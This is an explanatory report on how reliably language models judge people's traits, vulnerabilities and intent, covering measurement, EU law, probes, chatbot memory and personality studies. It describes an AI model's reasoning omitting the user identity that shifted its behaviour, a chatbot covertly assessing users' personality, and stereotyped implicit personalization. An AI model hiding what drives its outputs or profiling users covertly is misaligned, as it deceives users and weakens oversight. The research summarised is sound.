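# How reliably language models judge people's vulnerabilities and motives

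## What it means for a model to judge a person

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. People tell chatbots a good deal about themselves, and the replies often depend on conclusions that the user never stated, such as that the user is about fourteen, is close to a breakdown, or wants a chemical for a bad purpose. Companies, clinicians and researchers also use language models deliberately to draw such conclusions from essays, social media posts, interview transcripts or case files. In this report, a model judges a person when its output contains a statement or a score about them that goes beyond what the text or record says. This definition applies whether or not the model understands the person.

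Suppose a user writes to a chatbot late one evening: "I've been awake since four again. My brother won't answer my calls, and a man online says he can get into my brother's phone tonight if I pay first. I'm always the one who has to fix things. Should I do it?" A model could infer at least four different things from this message, and each inference would need its own kind of evidence.

The remark about always having to fix things might point to a trait, a lasting disposition that differs between people, such as a tendency to worry. A trait has to show on many occasions, so one bad night isn't enough to establish it. The usual check is a long questionnaire or ratings from people who have known the writer for years.

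Waking at four might point instead to a state, a passing condition such as a low mood this week. A clinician's interview could confirm it, but only if it took place close to the time of the message. If the writer were well six weeks later, that would not show that the model had been wrong.

The writer's half-willingness to pay a stranger up front suggests susceptibility, which is how much a given influence would change what a person believes or does. This is the hardest of the four to check because it requires comparing what the writer does after the stranger's offer with what the writer would have done without it, and nobody can observe both. Researchers can send an offer to a random half of a group and compare the halves, but they learn more about groups this way than about this writer. Even if the writer paid, that would not show that the offer caused the payment, since a desperate person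 might have looked for someone to hire anyway.

A model may also judge intent, which is what a person means to bring about, and motive, which is why the person acts. Read literally, the message asks about paying someone to break into another person's phone. The writer may intend to find out whether a missing brother is alive, or to read his private messages, and the motive may be fear, jealousy or money. The evidence would have to come from earlier messages, from what the writer does next and from the writer's own account, which is least trustworthy when the intent is bad.

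Vulnerability overlaps with these four. It is a condition or circumstance that makes a person easier to harm, such as distress, youth or isolation. It differs from susceptibility, since the sleepless writer is vulnerable but might still see through the stranger at once, while a cheerful person with plenty of friends might pay.

A reference standard is the measure that researchers treat as the truth when they score a judgement. It may be a questionnaire, a clinician's rating or a later event. Comparing a model's judgements with a personality questionnaire tests how well it judges traits, so a good result is very little evidence of how well it judges intent.

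### From text to action

A model's judgement affects someone only after several steps. The model infers an attribute, such as low mood, from cues in a text or a record, such as the word "always" or the hour of waking. It gives the attribute a score, and often states a confidence. A score above a threshold that someone has set counts as a yes and triggers an action. The chatbot may show a helpline number, refuse the request or lock the account, or the company may refer the user to the police.

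*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads a user's exported ChatGPT history and displays conclusions a model could draw from it. In the worked example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note to her manager. The software first extracts the facts that she wants the note edited, woke up with a fever again, and says she can send a client handoff tonight. From these it infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill, which she never said. Monteiro and colleagues use the word "inference" only for this second step, and treat the extracted facts as the kind chatbots already store as "memory". The woman could check a stored fact against her own messages, but the messages alone cannot confirm the inference.

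The 78% is the software's own estimate. It is trustworthy only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its judgements are right. About 78% of the inferences it makes with 78% confidence should be true.

Any step can be wrong even if the others are right. The user with the missing brother may have pasted in a passage from a short story, so the text is not about the user. Someone may wake at four because they work in a bakery. The score may be sound but the threshold so low that every tired person gets a helpline number. Or every earlier step may be right and the action still bad, as when a chatbot ends the conversation with someone who badly needed to talk.

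*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active assessment, in which the model asks questions as an interviewer would, from passive assessment of existing writing, such as diaries or posts. A further group of methods adds speech, facial expressions or physiological signals. People who answer an interviewer's questions usually know they are being assessed, but people whose old posts are given to a model may not.

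Psychologists and companies use models to estimate personality, usually on the Big Five scales of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Chatbot providers and health services use them to look for signs of a suicidal crisis. Some services predict a user's age so they can apply stricter rules to minors. Chatbots refuse requests whose wording suggests harmful intent. Employers can run staff messages through a model to look for misconduct or falling morale. Advertisers, campaigners and fraudsters can tailor a persuasive message to what a model infers about the reader.

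Li and colleagues conclude that language models can serve as auxiliary instruments under controlled conditions but cannot yet replace validated tests or clinical judgement where the stakes are high. Much of the evidence they review comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so their assessment of model performance may be out of date. Their call for validation is still relevant, because even a stronger model has to be tested against a reference standard to establish that it measures what its users think it measures.

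### Harm from right and wrong judgements

A correct judgement can hurt the person it describes if the wrong party has it. Suppose a model correctly infers that the person who wrote the evening message is frightened and exhausted. A chatbot could use that judgement to suggest ringing the brother's friends before paying anyone, but the man who sells access to phones could use it to raise his price.

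A model can harm people by attributing a vulnerability or motive to someone who doesn't have it (a false positive) or by missing one that someone does have (a false negative). After a false positive, a worried sibling may be accused of planning a crime, or an adult may lose access to a service because the model took them for a child. After a false negative, a person in crisis may get no help.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes OxRec, an algorithm the Dutch probation service used to estimate people's risk of reoffending. OxRec is not a language model, but it also turns records about a person into a score that informs a decision. The service used it around 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. At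 that rate, about 11,000 assessments a year would be wrong. This figure combines overestimates of risk, which harm the person assessed, with underestimates, which put possible victims in danger.

People seem to feel both kinds of harm when they see what a model can infer about them. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. Curiosity was a more common reaction than distress, but most participants found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, while others were correct but revealed things the participant wanted hidden or saw no reason for the system to know. Participants were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, and much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using them. The sample was small, and people who agree to upload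 their chat history to a research tool may be more relaxed about sharing it than most. However, participants who reported high concern about privacy were also comfortable with the provider's use.

### The basic measures

Most of the measures researchers use to score such judgements fit into one small table. In a hypothetical example, 100 people each write a message. A clinician interviews all of them the same day and finds 10 in serious distress, and a model flags 17 of the messages.

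| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the condition, here 10 in 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. (The software that Monteiro and colleagues built also displays a "sensitivity" score, but it is an unrelated estimate of how private an inference is.) Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 81 of 90, or 90%.

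Those two figures are calculated from people whose condition is already known. Someone who has to act on a flag needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here it is 8 of 17, or 47%, so more than half of the flags are false alarms, even though the model catches most true cases and clears most people without the condition. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the positive predictive value falls further as the condition becomes rarer.

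Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, doesn't show this. The model gets 89 of the 100 people right. A program that never flagged anybody would get 90 right, but it would miss all 10 people it should have flagged.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. It is most at home with graded scores, such as a model's estimate of extraversion set against a questionnaire, but it works for the table too if a flag and a finding of distress each count as 1 and their absence as 0:

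r = (8 × 81 − 9 × 2) / √(17 × 83 × 10 × 90) ≈ 0.56

The square of r is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other set accounts for, here about 31%. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant error. A model that scored everyone exactly ten points too high would have a perfect r of 1 but would still push many people over a fixed threshold.

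Reliability is how far a judgement stays the same when someone repeats it, rewords the instructions or gives the task to another judge. Suppose a model flags 17 out of 100 people, and a second run with slightly different instructions also flags 17, but only 10 of them are the same. The totals match, but the judgement has changed for 14 people, seven flagged only in the first run and seven only in the second.

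Validity is how far a judgement measures what its users say it measures. A model that flagged every message sent after midnight as a sign of distress would be perfectly reliable, but it would be measuring the time of day. Validity also depends on the reference standard. If the clinician in the example misses distress in people who hide it well, the columns of the table are wrong and the error affects every figure above.

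The evidence on reliability and validity is mixed. Li and colleagues report that model ratings of engagement in therapy sessions were internally consistent and agreed well with human coders. Agreement with coders is weaker evidence of validity than agreement with the patients' actual condition, because the coders and the model may make the same mistake. The same survey lists sensitivity to prompt wording, which threatens reliability, and limited testing across cultures among the unsolved problems. Because of that limited testing, validity outside the tested groups is largely unknown.

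### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, addresses both exploitation and false suspicion. Point (b), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out four conditions that must all hold. Someone must market the system, put it into service or use it. The system must exploit one of the listed vulnerabilities. The exploitation must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, so intent is not required. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

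The Commission gives the example of an AI system that singles out older people with reduced cognitive capacity for scams. But the legal idea of vulnerability is narrower than the ordinary one. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone may experience it. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under point (a), which covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. If the sleepless writer is an adult with a job and no disability, point (b) would probably not protect them, however vulnerable they were that night. Point (b) also does not prohibit inferring vulnerability, so a system that detects distress and offers a helpline does not violate it.

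Point (d) prohibits AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime when the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The Act's examples of these traits extend well beyond psychology and include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The prohibition does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. Other additions to a profile may also take a system outside the prohibition, but the Commission wants them to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

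The Future of Privacy Forum reads point (d) as a narrow ban that leaves crime prediction in general lawful. The ban does not cover forecasts about places or predictions of administrative offences. Tools that support a fact-based human assessment of offending count as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The ban applies to private firms mainly when they exercise public powers, act for the police or are legally required to screen customers, as banks are for money laundering.

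Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on enforcing them apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most member states told the Commission that they saw no need to change the list of prohibitions yet, mainly because they had little experience applying it. The report also notes that the most harmful self-help chatbots may fall under points (a) and (b). In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left points (b) and (d) unchanged but added prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material. The new prohibitions took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

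Breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a page on an independent information site about the Act. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and authorities must assess each case on its own facts.

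## How a model forms a picture of someone from text

Judgements about a person commonly come from a language model in three ways. Someone can ask the model for a rating, a researcher can train a separate scorer on the numbers the model computes from a text, or an assistant can draw a conclusion without being asked while helping with something else.

These routes go wrong at different points, and a theory about human judges helps to locate them. In 1995 the psychologist David Funder proposed the realistic accuracy model to explain how people can judge each other's personalities correctly. It has four steps. The person must do something relevant to the trait, so a worrier must show worry outwardly. The behaviour must be available to the judge. The judge must detect it, and must then draw the right conclusion from it. Funder treated the steps as multiplying together, so accuracy falls to zero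 if any one fails completely. If each step worked 80% as well as it could, the whole chain would work only about 41% as well as it could (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Text limits what information about a person is available before the model makes any judgment. The writer with the missing brother may have a shaking voice and an otherwise well-run life, but a model given only the message doesn't have access to either.

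### A prompted rating

A psychologist might give a model the writer's message and a definition of neuroticism, then ask it to rate the writer from 1 to 5 and give reasons. This is a zero-shot rating, because nobody has trained the model on labelled examples of the task.

The model produces the rating the same way it produces any other text. It gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the software picks one. Suppose the model gives "3" a probability of 0.3, "4" a probability of 0.5 and "5" a probability of 0.2. The software can report the most likely score, which is 4, or the average weighted by probability, which is 3.9.

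The layout of the question can shift these probabilities. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models multiple-choice questions about users, such as "What is most likely true about this user's underlying intent?" A model may favour option A regardless of that option's content, and a single prompted rating does not correct for this kind of bias. The researchers therefore used at least four layouts per question, placed every answer under every letter and averaged the results.

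A model generates each token from the tokens before it, so its reasons can influence its score only if it writes them first. Even then, they may leave out what drove the score. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, decided against simply asking a chatbot to explain itself, because language models often give convincing but spurious accounts of their own output.

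Prompted ratings often fail at Funder's last step, using the cue. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, list users' lasting attributes from their chat histories, with reasons and a confidence score for each. Human annotators then accepted or rejected the results, and found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes when the conversations came from real people instead of simulated ones.

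A second model sorted the doubtful attributes by type of error. In 54% of them, Llama had inferred a stable trait from narrow evidence, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Another 16% were failures of relevance, in which Llama treated the content of a task as information about the user. For example, it attributed five years of marketing experience to a user who had asked for a fictional cover letter. The annotators agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the exact shares would probably change with other annotators.

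### A trained scorer

A trained scorer replaces the written instructions with examples. A language model holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activations, for each token at each of its layers. A researcher collects texts from people who have also filled in a questionnaire, runs the texts through the model, and combines the hidden states into one list of numbers for each person. A regression then predicts the questionnaire score from that list:

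predicted score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x values are the numbers for one person, and the fitting procedure chooses the b and weights w that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. The researcher then tests the result on people whose data weren't used in the fitting. Fine-tuning also adjusts the language model's own weights to the task.

In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) report that most systems for assessing authors use hidden states but vary widely in which part of the model they take them from. The researchers also see a need for models that represent the author as well as the document.

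Training can improve how models use cues. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small and fairly old language model, on their annotators' labels to catch unsupported attributes. It had a sensitivity of 93% and a positive predictive value of 59%, compared with 97% and 46% for GPT-5.4 with a prompt rewritten to warn of common errors. On F1, which combines the two measures, RoBERTa scored 0.73 and the best prompted model 0.63. Checking claims about people against a conversation is a narrower task than judging the people, but the result shows that training on a few thousand human judgements can let a small model outperform a much larger one.

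A trained scorer's weakness is that it uses any pattern that goes with the label, whether or not the pattern has to do with the trait. If most of the anxious people in the training data were students, words about exams would raise the anxiety score, and a relaxed teacher who wrote about marking exams would be scored as anxious. Testing on held-out people from the same sample wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the pattern holds there too.

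### Inference nobody asked for

An assistant that adapts to its users may act on a conclusion about them without stating it. Researchers can find such conclusions by changing the cues in a conversation and comparing the replies.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50 sets of matched conversations. In some versions, the user mentioned foods, hobbies, slang or cultural references associated with a race, gender or age group, but never named the group. A neutral version covered the same topics. Every conversation ended with the same request for five film recommendations. Cues associated with Black users and with children significantly changed all five models' recommendations, while cues associated with white users had no significant effect on any model's. The changes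 often followed stereotypes.

The team also measured how far the cues moved the model's activations from those for the neutral conversation. This distance correlated with the change in recommendations, at up to 0.87 where the recommendations changed a lot and much more weakly where they hardly changed. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, such as race and age, the recommendations shifted 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate effects. Real users give many cues at once, so tests with one cue at a time are a poor guide to how much their recommendations would shift.

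A name can be a cue as well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the user's account e-mail address in the text the model reads. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. The average effects were small. For instance, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower for well-known AI researchers than for ordinary users. The effects were larger for some individuals. On borderline requests, Claude showed suspicion 7.3 points less often towards Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more often towards the linguist Emily Bender.

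Claude's visible reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials, so anyone relying on it to find out whether the user's identity mattered would have concluded that it didn't. In Funder's terms, availability and detection are excellent here, but relevance is doubtful, because a famous name is weak evidence of why someone wants an answer. Users who never see the inference also can't correct it.

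### Probes and the wording-only baseline

A probe is a small classifier that reads an attribute from a model's internal activations. It works like the trained scorer above, but researchers use it to find out what the model itself represents. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

Chen and colleagues used probes to test whether LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, forms a picture of its user. They had this model and GPT-3.5 role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, which produced 13,900 conversations in which the user's attribute was known. They added "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained the probes on the 5,120 activations at the last token. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training.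 Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the chatbot has an internal model of the user.

In slides for a talk later that year, Viegas (2024), one of the study's co-authors, questioned whether the probe captures the attributes of users or "merely the attributes of their words". The slides give the example of the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", from which the probe predicts a wealthy user.

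Garg tested this doubt in *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) by training a classifier on the same conversations. The classifier used no language model, only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy cannot show that the model inferred anything.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Wording only | Chen and colleagues' probe | Wording only, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's |
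|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 90% |

Every probe score lies within the margin of error of the wording-only score, probably because of the role-play instructions. The prompt for male users, for instance, told GPT-3.5 to make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender, so the wording itself revealed it. The last column shows that part of the wording classifier's success came from the style of whichever model wrote the conversation. Garg lists no published probe score for that harder test, which might have separated the two explanations.

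Garg expresses the comparison as the share of the available room that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − wording only) / (best possible − wording only)

A different probe, which separates true statements from false ones, scored 97% on a new type of statement, while predictions based on wording alone scored 49%. The best possible score was 100%, so the probe recovered 48 of the 51 remaining points, or 94%. For gender in the role-played conversations, there were only 8 points to recover, too few for a confident conclusion.

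After the reanalysis, the 94% to 98% figures no longer count as evidence that the chatbot models its user. As Garg points out, the chatbot may still have such a model, because it could work out a user's age from the same words that a simple classifier relies on. The reanalysis also doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' other main test. They changed the internal representation of an attribute and found that the answers changed to match on at least 28 of 30 questions per attribute, with GPT-4 as the judge. The representation therefore affects what the chatbot writes, but it is still unclear whether it represents the user or a set of associations with words like "Rolls-Royce".

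Chen and colleagues also tried the probes on 19 real people. After six turns of conversation, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 were adults with college degrees, and 11 were women. Someone who guessed "adult, college-educated woman" every time would have scored between 82% and 86%, depending on whether the two oldest participants were over 64. In one conversation, a man asked for advice on an outfit and the chatbot suggested dresses. The probe classified him as female, which was wrong but apparently matched the chatbot's picture of him.

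### Reading out the model's own answers

That case shows that a probe can target either the user's real attributes or the attributes the model assigns to the user. Belief Self-Distillation, a method Holmov and colleagues published in September 2026, targets only the attributes the model assigns. It covers 13 attributes, five of them demographic (gender, continent, education, income and political orientation). The other eight concern the user's behaviour and state of mind, including good or bad intent, emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user wants the truth or just confirmation.

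The method starts from the model's multiple-choice answers about a user, with the rotated options described earlier. It then learns to compress the activations for the whole conversation into 128 numbers that can reproduce those answers. It was trained on about 58,000 texts, roughly half of them real conversations and the rest prompts written to get around a model's safety rules.

Holmov and colleagues checked the readout on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Probes on the 128 numbers recovered the model's answers almost as well as probes on the full activations. Their average macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, was at most 0.04 lower. The team also trained probes in the older way, on prompts that began with an artificial cue about the user. Those scored 0.98 or 0.99 on more prompts of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural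 conversations, where the new method reached 0.66 to 0.68. Some of that gap is probably because the new method was trained on natural conversations. Even so, the older probes' large drop suggests that probes trained on artificial cues work poorly on ordinary chats. The study also found that whether Llama-3.1-8B refuses a harmful request depends partly on the intent it has inferred, even when the request stays the same.

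Averaging all the user readouts gives a default user. In all three models this was an apolitical, middle-income European man with a neutral mood and good intentions, though confidence was high only for the good intentions. These results don't measure how accurately the models judge people, because each readout is compared with the model's own answer, and the two could match perfectly even if the model was wrong about every user.

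Another recent method, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description. In Claude models, the descriptions include user traits such as gender. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so they need checking too.

### Memory as a stored judgement

The inferences described so far last for one conversation, but assistant memory can make them last much longer. The chatbot saves a short sentence about the user and adds it to the text that the model reads in later conversations. If the sleepless writer's message produced the entry "User has insomnia", a later conversation about a job application would start from that sentence, with no mention of the missing brother or the single bad night that explained it. The entry is then an available and easily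 detected cue, even if the evidence for it is weak.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, most of them in Europe and the United States. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something. GPT-4o classified 52% as containing psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. The researchers found 84% of the entries directly grounded in what the user had written. About 330 were not, and even a grounded entry can be out of date or too general.

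*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports a larger audit of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who exported their full histories in February 2026. Llama-3.3-70B labelled each conversation for health information and privacy risk. Two researchers checked 200 of the labels and judged 94% correct. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information.

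The same people's histories contained 7,051 memory entries, from 766 users. Zaman and Hoque searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember this", in several languages and allowing for misspellings, and found one in fewer than 5% of cases. By this measure, ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked. Dash and colleagues found an almost identical figure, but they also searched for keywords, and both searches would miss requests worded unusually.

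According to Zaman and Hoque, chatbot memory turns passing symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. In one of their examples, which have identifying details replaced, someone asks about a current illness and the saved entry reads "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". The entry is in the present tense and has no end date, so it would still describe the user as ill after the fever had gone, unless the user found it in the settings and deleted it. Zhang and colleagues' annotators caught the same overgeneralising, but here the chatbot stores the result.

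The examples show that this happens, but Zaman and Hoque don't count how often. Their figures give little sign that the most sensitive material is more likely to be stored in memory. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but 4% of those in memory, and the share of high-risk items was 3.6% in both. They classed 41% of memory entries as health disclosures, but more than half of these were details such as age, gender or occupation. Dash and colleagues, who used the definitions in European data protection law, found health information in only about 4% of entries. The gap is probably due mostly to the different definitions, though the different countries may also contribute.

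Both audits describe an older version of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI has since announced a system it calls "dreaming", which runs in the background and combines information from many conversations. This gives the system more chances to record that a cough has cleared up, but also more material for inferences that no single conversation would support.

### A profile from one conversation

A model can learn a lot about someone from one conversation, even without memory of earlier ones. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured how much of a person's profile a model can reconstruct from a single chat about mental health. They took 240 profiles from a US national health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person, and GPT-5.4 played a supportive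 chatbot that had not seen the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, making up to three ranked guesses for each.

The model found enough evidence to guess about 9 of the 21 attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. That makes 6.9 correct attributes, or 33% of the profile. Counting a correct answer anywhere among its three guesses raises the figure to 41%. The lower figure is more informative because three guesses cover every possible value of some attributes, such as the distress scale, which has only three levels.

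In the most extreme case, the first guesses got 11 attributes right. Counting all three guesses, 15 were right, which together described a 43-year-old woman who worked in medicine, lived with her child, had diagnoses of anxiety and depression, and had recently stopped seeing a counsellor. People in serious distress were no more exposed than people in mild distress, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more.

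Garg's objection to role-played data also applies here, because a model wrote the users' lines from a profile. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by telling Claude to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. They also compared the results with transcripts of real counselling sessions. GPT-5.4 inferred 9.1 attributes per conversation from the real sessions, almost the same number as from the simulated ones.

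The traits that GPT-5.4 could infer were very different, though. It inferred how depressed the person was in 86% of the synthetic conversations and 27% of the real ones, and the person's sex in 25% of the synthetic conversations and 86% of the real ones. Real clients apparently reveal more about who they are in passing, and less about their symptoms, than Claude's imitations of them do. The study therefore probably overstates how much a real conversation reveals about mental health and understates how much it reveals about age, sex and education. The real transcripts came without profiles to check against, so the accuracy of the guesses about real clients is unknown.

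## How accurately models infer personality

Most studies of personality inference compare a model's scores with people's own scores on a Big Five questionnaire. The questionnaire measures how people describe themselves, which may differ from how they behave or how others see them. A high correlation therefore shows that the model can predict how people describe themselves.

### Facebook posts and conversations

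*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) reports one of the first tests of how well a general-purpose chatbot infers personality. It used old Facebook posts from 1,000 adults, with an average age of 24, who had taken a personality test through a Facebook app. The test had 100 questions from the public International Personality Item Pool (IPIP). Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's latest 200 status updates, about 3,400 words, in batches of 20. They asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait, repeated every request three times and averaged the answers.

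The average correlation with the self-ratings was .29. GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 (.31 against .27), but the difference was not significant for any single trait. Earlier systems trained on labelled Facebook data averaged .37. A chatbot with a short prompt and no training for the task therefore came fairly close to them, and anyone could use it without collecting labelled data.

The models' errors varied with the gender and age of the people who wrote the posts. Both models' scores were further from the self-ratings for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, but GPT-4 had larger errors for women on extraversion. GPT-3.5 also had larger errors for the older half of the sample on openness and conscientiousness, and smaller ones on agreeableness. GPT-4's errors did not differ by age. The correlations between the models' scores and the self-ratings,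 calculated within each group, did not differ significantly by gender or age. The models apparently ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against other women, even though their scores for men were less accurate on three traits. This difference in accuracy would matter if someone applied the same cut-off to everyone.

For 68 of the users, Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends. The friends' ratings correlated with the self-ratings at .30 on average, and with the models' scores at .27 or .28. On conscientiousness, the models and the friends agreed with each other more than either agreed with the user. The users may have misjudged themselves, or the friends and the models may have made the same mistake, but the sample is too small to tell which.

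In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) then tested whether a chatbot does better when it can ask questions. They had 566 US adults each send 15 messages to a chatbot running on GPT-4 and then fill in the BFI-2, a 60-question personality questionnaire. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, but not what the study was about. They were randomly assigned to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed in their instructions. The average correlation between inferred and questionnaire scores was .117 with the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, .218 with an instruction to get to know the user, and .443 with instructions to work out the user's Big Five traits without revealing this. In the third version, correlations for individual traits ranged from .245 to .640.

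Participants found the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the getting-to-know-you chat. A company or a fraudster could therefore steer a conversation to assess someone's personality without making it noticeably less enjoyable.

### What a correlation means for one person

Suppose that an employer only wants to know whether an applicant is more or less extraverted than the median person. If the model's scores and the questionnaire scores are jointly normal (both follow a bell curve, and the relation between them is a straight line with random scatter), the chance that the model puts the applicant on the correct side is

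chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from geometry. Put both scores in standard units, so that each median is 0. The questionnaire score y then equals r times the model's score x, plus a part that is independent of x:

y = r·x + √(1 − r²)·z

The point (x, z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, because x and z are normal and independent. The line where x changes sign and the line where y changes sign cross at the origin at an angle of arccos(r). The model and the questionnaire disagree about the applicant only if the point falls in one of the two opposite wedges with that angle. The probability that they disagree is therefore arccos(r)/π, and the probability that they agree is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

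At r = .29, a model has about a 59% chance of placing someone on the correct side of the median, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At r = .40, the chance is 63%. It is 65% for the covert chatbot (r = .443) and 54% for the plain assistant (r = .117). Among 1,000 applicants, a model with r = .29 would place about 594 on the correct side and 406 on the wrong one. Many of the 406 would be close to the median, where the mistake is small, but the employer couldn't tell which ones.

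The same correlation can be valuable to someone who deals with large groups. An advertiser who shows one message to a million supposed extraverts and another to a million supposed introverts only needs to classify people correctly more often than chance.

### Strong and weak results

The strongest result of 2026 comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*). The study used seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, to score the personalities of people who had recorded whatever came to mind and people who had kept daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as several usual benchmarks did, such as ratings by other people and purpose-built machine learning systems. The scores also predicted daily behaviour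 and mental health outcomes, which is important because a model could match people's self-image without predicting anything else about them.

The study's two samples together had just over 160 people, according to the University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what's on your mind*. The announcement opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but later says that the study did not test this. The comparison apparently relies on how well friends and relatives did in earlier research with other participants.

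*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results from 555 interviews with US adults. Interviewers asked about the previous day, a continuing difficulty and how the person was coping with it, and a recent bad experience and a recent good one. The researchers analysed the interviews of the 518 people who also completed the BFI-10, a questionnaire with two questions per trait. They tested GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Llama-3.3-70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

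The study's supplement, *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), reports a highest correlation of .27, for a single question about whether the person tends to be lazy. For whole traits, the highest was .25, for conscientiousness with GPT-4.1 Mini. When simply asked for scores, the four models had correlations for extraversion between −.11 and .04, which is no better than guessing.

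The scores were nonetheless very consistent, so someone who checked only for consistency would have had reason to trust them. When GPT-4.1 Mini rated 50 of the transcripts three times, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when repeated ratings are identical, was between .81 and 1.00 for every trait.

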